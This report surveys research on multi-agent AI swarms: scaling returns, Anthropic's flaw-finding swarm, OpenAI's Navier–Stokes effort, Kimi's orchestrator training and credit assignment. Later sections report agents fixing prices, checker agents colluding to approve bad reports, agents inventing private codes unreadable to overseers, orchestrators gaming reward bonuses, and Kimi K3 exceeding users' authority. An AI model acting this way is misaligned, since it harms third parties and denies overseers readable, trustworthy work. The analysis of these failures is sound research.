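Agents can also share an error because they lack the same fact. If the reliable sales figures cost €6,000 and nobody has bought them, 100 subagents will base their estimates on the same free news articles. Buying the figures would improve the average estimate more than adding 900 subagents.

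### Building on each other's findings

Cooperation can achieve more than averaging when one agent's discovery lets another make progress. Suppose a proof needs two ideas, and each agent has a 5% chance of finding each idea. An agent working alone finds both 0.25% of the time, so if 50 agents work separately, there is a 12% chance that at least one completes the proof.

If the agents post their ideas where all the others can read them, it no longer matters which agent finds which idea. The group finds each idea 92% of the time and both 85% of the time. This assumes that agents recognise a useful idea before the proof is complete, which is harder than checking a finished proof. The groups in Anthropic's experiments that ignored a member's decisive fact would have wasted much of this advantage.

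Sharing information also takes more work as a team grows. A team of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could talk to each other, which is 45 pairs for 10 agents and 4,950 for 100. If each of 100 agents sends every other agent an update of 200 tokens, the team has to read nearly two million tokens per round. A forum or an orchestrator reduces the number of channels, but agents have to search a forum for the posts that matter to them, and an orchestrator has to read everything.

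| Agents | Times as fast, if a tenth of the work cannot be split | Chance of at least one success, at 5% per attempt | Equivalent independent judgments, at a correlation of 0.3 | Pairs that could talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 40% | 2.7 | 45 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 99.4% | 3.3 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | Nearly 100% | 3.3 | 499,500 |

Beyond 100 agents, only the last column keeps growing quickly, and it measures a cost.

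Anthropic compared a cooperating swarm with independent agents in a search for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The swarm had 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview. They shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings and chose where to look. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. Each independent agent searched a part of the code that Anthropic had assigned to it.

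| | Cooperating swarm | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per flaw | About 100,000 | About 310,000 |

The swarm appears three times as efficient as the independent agents, but roughly half of its finds lay outside the core code, where the independent agents had to search. Within that code, Anthropic judges the cost per find to be comparable. Much of the swarm's advantage may therefore come from being free to search wherever flaws were easiest to find, and independent agents could be given the same freedom.

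The swarm found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. Its agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of search, and Anthropic predicts that such coordination will eventually beat uncoordinated searching. But it had not clearly done so yet on the part of the code where the two methods can be compared.

Cooperating agents have also produced new results in mathematics. In *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (2026), agents built on models from different developers chose their own research directions and wrote a shared scientific literature without a coordinator. They worked on 12 construction problems and two further case studies, and obtained new results on five problems. One was an arrangement of 604 spheres that all touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions. Using different model families may reduce shared errors,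 but we can't tell from a list of discoveries how many a single agent would have made with the same number of tokens.

### Which tasks gain from a team

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure to find out when a team beats one agent. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Teams had at most four agents.

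The researchers compared a single agent with four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents did not communicate, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, while in decentralised teams the agents debated as peers. Hybrid teams had an orchestrator but also let the other agents exchange messages. The table gives the average success rate across models.

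| Task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63%, centralised | 55%, independent |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35%, decentralised | 21%, independent |
| Office tasks | 63% | 66%, decentralised | 56%, independent |
| Repairing software | 52% | 51%, hybrid | 44%, independent |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35%, independent | 28%, centralised |
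| Making objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35%, hybrid | 17%, independent |

Across all tasks and kinds of team, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent on average. That average combines one large gain, on the financial tasks, with many losses. Without the financial tasks, teams did about 15% worse on average.

Financial analysis divides well among agents. In one run, an agent read news and regulation, another read company filings, and a third studied the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent doing the same work had to search one source after another and never went very deep.

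Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps that must be done in order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the object. A team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory. The team spent much of its effort on messages before a third agent did the only necessary work.

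In the financial results, independent teams raised success from 35% to about 55%, and an orchestrator raised it to 63%. About 70% of the improvement therefore came from agents covering more ground without communicating while they worked, and the rest came from the orchestrator's coordination.

Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, since there is less left to improve. This threshold is only a rough guide. Teams hardly helped on command-line tasks, even though a single agent was well below the threshold, and peer agents brought a small gain on office tasks, where a single agent was well above it. Whether the work divides naturally seems to matter more than how often a single agent succeeds.

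A statistical model the researchers built from such features correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of the combinations they had held back. It predicted the scores themselves much less accurately, explaining a little over a third of their variation.

In the paper, independent teams "amplify" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised ones. These figures measure extra work from coordination failures, estimated from the tokens in the agents' records, rather than how much more often tasks fail. The share of failed tasks rose by a factor of only 1.1 to 1.3. An orchestrator that checks results still seems to contain errors better.

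The comparison is also less equal than it appears. Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same maximum number of total steps, so each team member had fewer steps than a single agent, which is a handicap when one agent has to do the work in sequence. Yet they report that teams used between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent, depending on the team's structure. The extra tokens may therefore account for part of the gain on financial analysis, and they make the losses on other tasks look worse.

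Earlier research that Kim and colleagues cite had similar results. In one comparison, the benefit of teams shrank as the underlying models improved, and strong single agents often beat teams. In another, debate between agents did not reliably beat having one model answer several times and taking its most common answer. Extra answers can help even when agents don't talk to each other, so to show that conversation helps, a team has to beat a single agent that can use as many tokens as the team.

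### Organising the same agents differently

The size of a team can matter less than how its members work together. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a field called Agent Management Science, which would borrow ideas from research on human organisations and test them on agents. The paper's main example is a system for proving mathematical results.

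When agents share their reasoning, they tend to settle on one approach early and keep refining it even if it leads nowhere. Lattimer and colleagues call this an idea basin. In their phased system, agents explore alternative approaches, then a team checks each promising answer. They tested it with GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems from ArXivMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics.

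| Organisation | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Independent agents | 35% |
| Team of four | 57% |
| Phased organisation | 78% |

All three cases used the same model, so its skill cannot explain the difference. But the rates correspond to only about 8, 13 and 18 problems, and the phased system and the ordinary team differ by only five.

The amount of computing matters even more for interpreting the result. Exploring alternatives and checking answers both use tokens, and the success rates don't show whether the three systems used the same number. If every attempt had a 35% chance of solving every problem, at least one of two attempts would be right 58% of the time, and at least one of four would be right 82% of the time. With a good way to recognise the right answer, extra attempts could produce gains of about this size. The phased system clearly solves more problems, but its organisation explains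 the whole gain only if all three systems used the same amount of computing.

A second experiment somewhat supports the idea that structure itself matters. Lattimer and colleagues had the same ten agents work either as one group or as separate teams on tasks from the ProgramLab environment. The better structure gained up to 13 percentage points, but which structure was better depended on the task. A group can pool its findings quickly, while separate teams are less likely to converge on similar ideas.

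### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest known success of a swarm is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In September 2026, an OpenAI system proved that a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The question had been open for about 90 years and was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems.

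According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the agents ran on a new internal model much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and they could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI divided them into groups and let them send messages only within their own group. Some groups tried to prove that fluids always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at the same time.

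OpenAI first spread its agents across all the open Millennium Prize Problems and a few easier problems. One of these was a similar question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.

The researchers encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, they used Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts for the others. The successful group, which received such guidance, reached its proof about 88 hours after the first agents had started. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

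OpenAI's agents used about 130 billion output tokens and sent 2.7 million messages on the problem. If 10,000 agents did all the work, each wrote an average of about 13 million tokens and sent about 270 messages, or three an hour. That many agents form nearly 50 million pairs, so even if every message had gone to a different pair, about 95% of the pairs would never have communicated. OpenAI's account does not explain how the agents divided the work or whether some led others.

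Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the wider effort's 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost about $6.5 million.

The proof shows that a swarm of this size can produce a major result, but not how much the swarm contributed. The model was new and unusually strong, and OpenAI replaced it with a version with more training during the work. The agents also had the Euler solution and selected insights from other groups. OpenAI reports no comparison with fewer agents using the same model, guidance and number of tokens. A group of 100 agents might have failed, or might have found the proof a few weeks later.

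The model deserves more of the credit for later results. In October, OpenAI published results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open mathematical problems it had tried, and 63% of those results were full solutions. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that each result took an average of three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. They very roughly estimate this at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000, which rules out a swarm of 10,000 agents. They consider at least three of the results to be of the standard that wins a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics.

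The Navier–Stokes effort used at least 6,500 times as many tokens as it took to produce one of these results. Evidently a strong model can solve some of the most important problems without a swarm. But OpenAI's October results cover about 9% of the problems it tried, and Navier–Stokes could have been as hard as the unsolved ones. Neither effort shows what the other method would have achieved on the same problem.

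### How fast the returns diminish

Some forecasts of rapid AI progress assume that millions of agents could do AI research in parallel and keep improving their successors. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that this overestimates the benefit of more agents. He thinks they mostly add speed, because they can solve many problems at once. They add much less to the ability to solve harder problems, where the gains shrink very quickly and may even stop. He therefore finds it hard to see even billions of copies of today's models making one breakthrough after another.

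Naam also points to a mismatch between AI activity and results. At OpenAI, token use per researcher grew 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran grew only 1.6-fold. These figures cover AI use in general, so they are weak evidence about swarms in particular, but they show why the number of agents or tokens is a poor measure of progress.

The arithmetic of averaging supports him most strongly. If 100 copies of a model already count as only 3.3 independent judges, a million copies will not judge much better. With repeated attempts, the benefit of adding more depends on how hard the problem is. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the first 50 attempts give a 92% chance of at least one success, and the next 50 add only 7 percentage points. If each has a one-in-a-million chance, 50 attempts will almost certainly all fail, but a million attempts have a 63% chance of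 at least one success. A huge swarm can therefore help substantially on a very hard problem if its attempts are independent and there is a way to identify one that worked.

The experiments are less conclusive. Kim and colleagues found no reliable benefit from the number of agents alone, but their teams had at most four agents, so the study cannot show what happens with a thousand. Anthropic's swarm kept finding new security flaws at a roughly constant rate. That also fits Naam's view, since he expects agents to help with broad tasks like finding many separate flaws. The swarm also stayed at 45 agents, so the result shows the effect of more time, not more agents.

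Ord's analysis of swarms finds that adding agents brings diminishing returns, but with no fixed ceiling. As Clark reports it, using ten times as many agents helps as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. If that held at every size, 100 agents would be equivalent to one agent with 9 to 25 times the tokens, and a million agents to one with about 700 to 16,000 times.

Extra tokens also have diminishing returns, so those large multiples produce more modest gains in performance. If a single agent gains 10 points on a test for every tenfold increase in tokens, ten times as many agents would add only 5 to 7 points, and a million agents would add 30 to 42. This helps explain why Ord and Naam reach different conclusions from similar patterns. Naam stresses how little each additional agent contributes to solving harder problems. Ord had hoped that swarms would scale badly enough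 to make an explosive rise in AI capabilities less likely, but concluded that they scale better than that.

The distinction between speed and intelligence is also less clear on very long jobs. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do as many hours of work as one agent would in 100 years. Much of that work was probably redundant. If Ord's estimate applied to such a large swarm, which is a long extrapolation, a single agent could have matched the swarm in ten months to six years. Mathematicians could have waited that long for Navier–Stokes, but few companies would wait six years for an answer. For them, a swarm that delivers it in four days makes possible a job that would take a single agent too long.

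Better organisation could also change how quickly returns diminish. Naam makes his conclusion conditional on agents not becoming much better at dividing problems, and Clark expects that agents that learn to coordinate could bring larger returns. If the phased organisation of Lattimer and colleagues keeps its advantage at equal cost, today's results understate what the same number of agents can do. The economist Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay, is unsure how much the argument matters while the underlying models keep improving at their current pace.

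A single agent's limited context could make swarms look better by comparison. Ord points out that the usual measurements stop before an agent has filled its context. GPT-5.6 Sol can hold a million tokens, and an agent that writes more than that has to compress its earlier work and may lose something important. Ord expects extra tokens to help a single agent somewhat less beyond that point. Each agent in the Navier–Stokes swarm wrote about 13 million tokens, so it must also have far exceeded a context of that size, but one agent doing all the work would have had to compress its notes thousands of times more often.

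## Training models to delegate and coordinate

Developers can get more out of the same agents by organising them better, but they can also train the agents to work together. A language model first learns to predict text, and Lan and colleagues point out that ordinary text rarely shows agents coordinating explicitly. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, where usually one user gives the instructions, the model works alone, and the score depends only on its own answer.

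A model trained only on tasks it does alone can score very well without learning to work with others. It reads thousands of instructions but never has to write any for a reader who lacks its context. It never receives a false report from a partner, and its score doesn't fall when it disrupts someone else's work.

Lan and colleagues saw an extreme result of this. They gave Tongyi DeepResearch, a small model for web research, a tool for starting subagents and detailed instructions that encouraged it to delegate, but the model never used the tool.

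It is less certain how well this account fits the leading commercial models. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic describe how agents work together in their products but do not disclose whether they train models specifically to coordinate.

### Training an orchestrator

Reinforcement learning can teach delegation if the score covers the whole team's result. Suppose the orchestrator attempts the market report four times. In each attempt, it decides what to delegate, writes the briefs, and combines the subagents' results. A grader scores each finished report, and the training algorithm compares each score with the average of the four, which is 60 here.

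| Attempt | Score | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|
| No subagents | 60 | 0 |
| Three subagents with clear briefs | 90 | +30 |
| Three subagents with overlapping briefs | 50 | −10 |
| Ten subagents | 40 | −20 |

The algorithm then makes the orchestrator's choices in the second attempt more likely and those in the last two less likely. Over many jobs, the orchestrator can learn when to delegate and how to write a useful brief, even if nobody has defined what makes a brief useful.

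This takes a lot of computing, because every score requires a complete run by the whole team. If the algorithm compares eight attempts at a job that takes 1,500 steps, it needs 12,000 steps to learn from that one job. Most of the academic methods Zhang reviewed trained on runs of only 10 to 100 steps, so they may work less well on long jobs than their results suggest.

The orchestrator may also never learn to delegate, even when delegation would help. Early in training, it writes poor briefs for subagents, so attempts with subagents tend to score lower than attempts without them. The algorithm then makes delegation rarer, and the orchestrator gets even less practice. The Kimi K2.5 technical report calls this serial collapse.

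### Kimi's agent swarm

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5 in early 2026. Zhang considers it the clearest public example of a model trained to orchestrate other agents. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how the Kimi Team taught the model to start subagents and run them in parallel.

The training changes only the orchestrator. The subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and the algorithm treats their reports as input to the orchestrator, like search results. The Kimi Team chose this because whether the final answer is correct does not show which subagents did good work. The team used small subagents at first to save computing, then moved to larger ones.

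The reward has three parts:

reward = performance + λ₁ × parallel work + λ₂ × finished subtasks

Performance is the quality of the final result. The second part gives the orchestrator a bonus for starting subagents, which counters serial collapse. On its own, that bonus would encourage the orchestrator to start many subagents without dividing the work sensibly, so the third part rewards subtasks that the subagents finish.

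An orchestrator could still collect both bonuses by handing out trivial subtasks. The Kimi Team therefore gradually reduced the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that by the end the reward depended only on performance. They did not publish the schedule, and Zhang found no established theory for choosing one.

The Kimi Team also limited the number of critical steps in each run. They counted these by adding, for each stage, the orchestrator's steps to those of the subagent that took the most steps. If the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which then take 20, 30 and 15 steps, the stage counts as 31. Adding a fourth subagent with a pointless 10-step task leaves the count at 31, while splitting the 30-step task into two halves of 15 reduces it to 21. The orchestrator therefore frees up steps for more work only by shortening the longest subagent task. But the limit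 doesn't discourage the agents from using many more tokens in total.

The practice tasks did not include instructions to delegate, but they favoured it because a single agent could hardly finish them within the allowed number of steps. Some required searching many independent sources, and others required following several lines of reasoning before combining them.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 alone | Kimi K2.5 with its swarm |
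|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, facts that are hard to find | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch, broad collection of information | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| The Kimi Team's own swarm tasks | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given level of quality 3 to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent, and this advantage grew as the required quality rose.

Most of the 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp may come from avoiding an overfull context, which doesn't require several agents. A single agent that discarded its old history when its context filled up scored 74.9, only 3.5 points below the swarm. The largest remaining gain is on tasks that the Kimi Team designed to reward parallel work.

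These comparisons also don't isolate the effect of the training, because the Kimi Team didn't compare the trained orchestrator with an untrained one that could start the same subagents. The team does report that accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose steadily during training.

Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once in the *SwarmBench* tests by Gao and colleagues, so its tendency to work in parallel seems to have carried over to an unfamiliar harness. But it did not save the most time in those tests.

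### Later Kimi models

The next version, Kimi K2.6, can direct up to 300 subagents over 4,000 steps, compared with 100 subagents and 1,500 steps for K2.5. Its reported BrowseComp score is 86.3 with the swarm and 83.2 with a single agent that manages its context. The swarm's lead of 3.1 points is about the same as it was for K2.5, despite the much higher limits.

Kimi K3, released in July 2026, scored 91.2 on BrowseComp without a swarm, according to Kimi (2026). K3 alone has therefore overtaken the previous model's swarm on this test. Kimi's announcement gives no swarm score for K3, so it is unclear how much K3 gains from subagents. The app does offer a K3 swarm, and Kimi's *Agent Swarm* lists the same limits and training method for it as for K2.6.

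Kimi warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when it meets a minor problem or an ambiguous request, and attributes this to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks. An orchestrator with this tendency could easily exceed its authority, so Kimi advises users to give it explicit limits.

In Kimi K2.5's training, a stage lasts until its slowest subagent has finished. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a more flexible system in which a subagent can pause mid-task and return control to the orchestrator. For example, if the subagent researching subsidies lacked access to a ministry database, it could request a different tool instead of wasting the rest of its run.

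### Learning from successful runs

Reinforcement learning can strengthen good delegation only after a model happens to produce it. Lan and colleagues avoided this problem with SearchSwarm by training a model on examples. They first had capable models work through research questions in a harness that gave detailed instructions for writing briefs. They then trained a smaller model to reproduce those models' output, including their reasoning, briefs and other tool calls.

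The examples came from two kinds of runs. In the first, one model served as both orchestrator and subagent, and the records of both roles were kept. In the second, a stronger orchestrator worked with a weaker subagent, and only the orchestrator's record was kept. Because the weaker subagents were less reliable, their orchestrators had to divide the work more deliberately and check the results more strictly.

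Lan and colleagues discarded every run that ended in a wrong answer. They also removed examples that showed bad habits, such as repeating a search or citing nonexistent sources. They trained the model to produce only the text that the orchestrator and subagents wrote, not the web pages or reports those agents received.

The starting point for the main experiment was Tongyi DeepResearch, the model that had never used the subagent tool.

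| Benchmark | Before training | SearchSwarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 43.4 | 68.1 |
| BrowseComp-ZH, the Chinese version | 46.7 | 73.3 |
| GAIA, questions that require tools | 70.9 | 82.5 |
| xbench-DeepSearch, research questions | 75.0 | 80.8 |

After training, more than 70% of the orchestrator's tool calls on both versions of BrowseComp started subagents. It often used its other calls to open pages that its subagents had cited and check their claims. This is encouraging because orchestrators in other experiments often passed on results without checking them.

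The same training data also worked with a different starting model. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, which had no previous training specific to web research, scored 66.5 on 200 BrowseComp questions.

Only part of the improvement comes from delegation. When Lan and colleagues removed the subagent tool, SearchSwarm scored 52.0 on the 200 questions, compared with 43.5 for the original model, a gain about a third as large as the gain with subagents. The examples apparently also taught the model to break down a question and keep track of its progress when working alone. MiroThinker-1.7-mini, a model of the same size, scored 67.9 with a different way of managing its context, so other methods can also produce such a score.

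SearchSwarm also improved at giving longer answers, even though its training examples contained only questions with short answers. Its average score on four benchmarks of open-ended research rose from 50.0 to 64.2. These tasks still involve finding and combining information, so the result provides little evidence about whether SearchSwarm could lead a programming team or negotiate over a budget.

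Selecting runs by their final answer can include bad decisions, because a team can succeed despite them. For example, an orchestrator might write a vague brief that the subagent happens to interpret correctly. *Training the Orchestrator* (2026) uses a similar method for planning problems, where a program can confirm that a plan is valid. If a run produces a valid plan, the method treats every choice of agent in that run as a correct example, even if a different agent would have helped more.

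*DynaFlow* (2026) found such limits after training an orchestrator on a stronger model's successful runs. The orchestrator still passed on information badly and made wrong judgements that led its team to wrong answers. A second round of training used more carefully selected examples.

### Finding out which agent earned the score

In Kimi's training, only the orchestrator learns. Developers who also want to train the other agents must work out how much each agent contributed to a shared score, a problem called credit assignment.

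Suppose one agent estimates the size of the Polish market and another collects competitors' prices. With both agents' work, the report scores 80. It would score 50 with only the market estimate, 30 with only the prices, and 20 with neither.

| Method | Credit for the market estimate | Credit for the prices | Runs needed with 2 agents | Runs needed with 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give everyone the shared score | 80 | 80 | 1 | 1 |
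| Measure the loss without each agent | 50 | 30 | 3 | 11 |
| Calculate the Shapley value | 40 | 20 | 4 | 1,024 |

Giving every agent the shared score takes the least work, but it allows free-riding. If the price agent does nothing, the report scores 50, and both agents receive 50. The method can also punish good work. If the price agent makes up its figures and the report fails, the market agent becomes less likely to repeat a search it did well. These errors tend to average out over enough runs, but jobs with more agents and steps need more runs.

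A more precise method credits each agent with the difference between the actual score and the score without that agent's contribution. Leaving out the market estimate lowers the score from 80 to 30, so the agent that supplied it receives 50. The price agent likewise receives 30. These credits add up to 80, although the two agents together raised the score by only 60, from 20 to 80. The total is too high because each agent's credit includes the extra benefit of having both pieces of information.

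The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, avoids this by averaging each agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined. The market agent adds 30 points if it joins first and 50 if it joins second, for an average of 40. The price agent adds 10 or 30, for an average of 20. The credits now add up to 60. But the number of possible combinations of agents doubles with each additional agent, so methods such as SHARP, which Zhang describes, test only a sample of them. The calculation also assumes a fixed team, while an orchestrator like Kimi's decides during the job how many agents to start.

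Training can also assign credit to individual messages. One warning that a plan will not work may save a run of 1,500 steps, but a shared score gives that warning no more credit than a routine update. A method called C3 replaces a message with alternatives and measures how the result changes. The idea is older than language-model agents. *Learning Self-Orchestration in Decentralized Agent Swarms* (2026) cites a 2018 paper by Foerster and colleagues on "counterfactual" training for groups of agents. As runs get longer, testing alternatives for every message soon takes too much compute.

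Several methods save computation by using a rougher estimate of how good each decision is. Puppeteer trains a second model, called a critic, to predict how well a job will turn out after each decision by the orchestrator. *Orchestra-o1* (2026) has Claude Haiku 4.5 grade possible decisions, using the correct answer and an expert's decision as a guide, so it doesn't have to rerun the subagents for every decision. The risk is that the orchestrator learns to make decisions that Haiku grades highly, which may differ from those that would have helped the subagents.

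*E³-Orch* (2026) keeps the subagents fixed and branches a run so that the orchestrator can try different decisions from the same point. Comparing the branches gives more direct evidence about a decision than comparing whole runs that differ in many ways. The paper's reward also accounts for the resources the work uses, which Kimi's critical steps largely leave out.

Developers can also reverse Kimi's arrangement and train a subagent while the main agent stays fixed. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) describes search agents that earn a reward when the main agent answers correctly using the documents they found. The search agent learns to find what the main agent needs, but it may become specialised in helping that particular agent.

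It is still especially hard to assign credit for some decisions. Judging whether a subagent was necessary requires knowing how the job would have gone without it. Among the work Zhang had collected by May 2026, no method addressed credit for the decision not to start a subagent, and none explicitly trained an orchestrator to decide when to stop. This gap is serious because lead agents often submit their work before their subagents have replied.

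### Practising with copies and with strangers

Models that work as peers need practice with partners that make their own decisions. Copies of the model are the most convenient partners because they are always available and improve at the same rate. Zhang lists several training methods based on self-play. But copies share the same habits, so a model can succeed with them without learning to find out what a partner intends.

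Practicing with copies of itself teaches an agent not to ask its partner which conventions to use. Suppose two agents fill in one price table, and there are four equally sensible ways to record a price: with or without tax, and in zloty or euros. Two copies choose the same way without discussing it and score 100. Asking first would lower their score to 95 because it takes time.

A stranger with its own habit would choose the same way only a quarter of the time. If a mismatch scores zero, the agent that doesn't ask averages 25 with strangers, while asking would still score 95. When a share s of the practice partners are strangers, and the agent can't tell which, not asking earns

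100 − 75 × s

on average. Asking is better once s exceeds 5/75, or about 7%. In this example, meeting a stranger in one of every fourteen practice runs would be enough to reward asking.

Some of the agents a model works with are slow or make things up, and others serve someone with different interests. To prepare for them, a model needs to practise with partners that behave differently, such as models from other developers, weaker models, and agents with private goals, because copies of one model under different names would add very little. Varied partners also make training harder, since the same behaviour can succeed with one partner and fail with another.

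SearchSwarm's training included a little of this variety, since some orchestrators worked with weaker subagents. Kimi's subagents varied in size, but all came from the same family of models. Neither project tested whether this variety helped with unfamiliar partners. To test this directly, researchers could train one copy of a model with copies of itself and another with varied partners, then pair both with agents that neither had encountered in training.

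Kimi K2.6 has a preview feature called Claw Groups, in which it coordinates people and agents running on any model. It assigns tasks according to each agent's skills and reassigns them when an agent fails. Claw Groups would be a good way to test how well a model cooperates with unfamiliar people and agents, but Kimi's announcement gives no results for the feature.

The coding agents' success with unfamiliar partners in Overcooked suggests that special training may not always be necessary. A capable model can sometimes reason about a new partner without having practised with one.

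### What a group reward can teach

Rewarding agents for group success encourages whatever raises the group's score, including behaviour that harms people outside the group. If the three competing sellers in the earlier example were rewarded for their combined profit, they would learn to fix prices. Anthropic's agents fixed prices even when each tried to maximise only its own profit, and a joint reward would strengthen the incentive.

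If an agent and its checker both receive a reward whenever the checker approves a report, the checker can learn to approve bad reports. Zhang warns that this can happen even without a shared reward, when both agents run on models from the same family and gradually drift together. Evidence from outside the models reduces the risk. For example, CriticLean trains a checker with results from the proof checker Lean, which does not drift with the models.

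Rewards can also make agents communicate worse. If a judge scores their messages, agents may write longer ones to earn more points. If the reward depends only on the group's result, it doesn't encourage agents to keep their messages readable to people. Two copies of a model could learn to use "K7" to mean that a price includes tax and installation. This would save tokens, but neither an employee reading the log nor an agent from another developer would understand it.

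Developers could require agents to explain their messages in plain language, but the explanations could be misleading if the reward depends only on whether they sound clear. Developers could also reward messages that a different model can use correctly, which would discourage private codes and prepare agents to work with unfamiliar agents.

### Training compared with instructions and software

Training is the slowest way to correct a failure. New instructions can work immediately, as they did at the simulated clinic, where agents began booking urgent patients much more reliably. Developers can also add a lead agent or have the harness enforce a rule. These methods have fixed different failures.

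| Failure | What helped | How far the gain carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Never starting subagents | Training SearchSwarm on successful runs | To open-ended research and to working alone |
| Working in sequence when parallel work is faster | Rewards for Kimi K2.5 | Partly to another harness |
| Not booking urgent patients | Clearer instructions | Tested only at the clinic |
| Ordering before reading messages | A check in the harness | To both models tested |
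| Exceeding the user's permission | Checking each action against the original request | To every combination of models tested, but not completely |
| Losing one programmer's work when merging | A lead agent or enforced rules | Tested on programming tasks |

Instructions help only if the model can already follow them and tends to do so. The instructions in the SearchSwarm harness helped DeepSeek V3.2, but Tongyi DeepResearch did not follow them until it had further training. The benefit also depends on the task. Instructions helped agents arranging group meals much less than they helped agents at the clinic.

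Sometimes the simplest fix is to use a stronger model as the orchestrator. In one experiment in *SwarmResearch* (2026), the orchestrator only had to choose which earlier solution each subagent should build on. MiniMax-M2.5 struggled even with that, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the orchestrator and kept MiniMax-M2.5 for the subagents.

Trained habits can depend on the harness too. The harness determines what a model sees and which actions it can take, so Zhang argues that training in one harness may not prepare a model for another. Kimi reports, for example, that K3's output can become very unstable if a harness doesn't return all of the model's earlier reasoning. A permission check in software is less sensitive to such changes, because it applies no matter which model requests the action.

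Training is most useful for judgements that nobody can write down as a rule, such as how much background a subagent needs or when another search is no longer worthwhile. So far, the clearest gains are in research tasks where an orchestrator controls its helpers. The tests of Kimi K2.5's swarm and of SearchSwarm did not include peers that break promises or agents that work for someone else.

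## Research attention to coordination and to single-model intelligence

Most published training for teamwork covers orchestrators and their subagents, and hardly any covers peers or agents with different principals. A common explanation is that AI researchers neglect coordination. Zhenting Qi, a Harvard doctoral student, says in the Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* that most progress in modern AI "has focused on making individual models stronger". *The Age of AI Societies* (Jennings, 2026) describes the field as preoccupied with "cognitive intelligence", meaning how well a single system reasons, learns and plans.

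Qi and Jennings both work on coordination, so they may be inclined to think it deserves more attention. Jennings also gives no figures, which makes the claim hard to test, because even a large field can receive a small share of all AI research.

### From cooperating programs to agent teams

Researchers have long studied coordination between agents. Jennings recounts in *The next frontier is not artificial intelligence, it's artificial societies* that in the earliest systems, tens of agents communicated and cooperated to reach a common objective. Researchers later turned from agents inside one organisation to agents with different owners and sometimes competing aims. They designed algorithms for forming teams, negotiating, and deciding whom to trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone developed their theory of delegation in the same period.

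These researchers already knew that better agents do not guarantee a better system. *Social Pathologies of Adaptive Agents* (Jensen and Lesser, 2002) described systems in which agents improve their own performance without improving that of the whole. Anthropic's agents that flooded a job queue with requests are a recent example. Other researchers studied mixed groups of people and programs. Gal and Grosz (2022) report that agents designed to complement human abilities led to better results than people or computers achieved alone.

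Research on multi-agent systems has its own conference, which met for the 25th time in May 2026. The programme included Wooldridge (2026), *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*. In a talk with the same title, Wooldridge presented today's agent teams as a continuation of earlier research on cooperation and distributed problem solving (summarised in NTU Singapore, *Rethinking Multi-Agent Systems in the Era of Large Language Models*).

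In December 2020, Allan Dafoe and colleagues, many of them at DeepMind, published *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. They proposed studying cooperation as an ability in its own right, made up of understanding others, communicating, making credible commitments and building institutions. The Cooperative AI Foundation started in 2021 with $15 million from a philanthropic funder. The research it now wants to fund includes work on failures that agents share because they are similar, and on which networks of agents are fragile.

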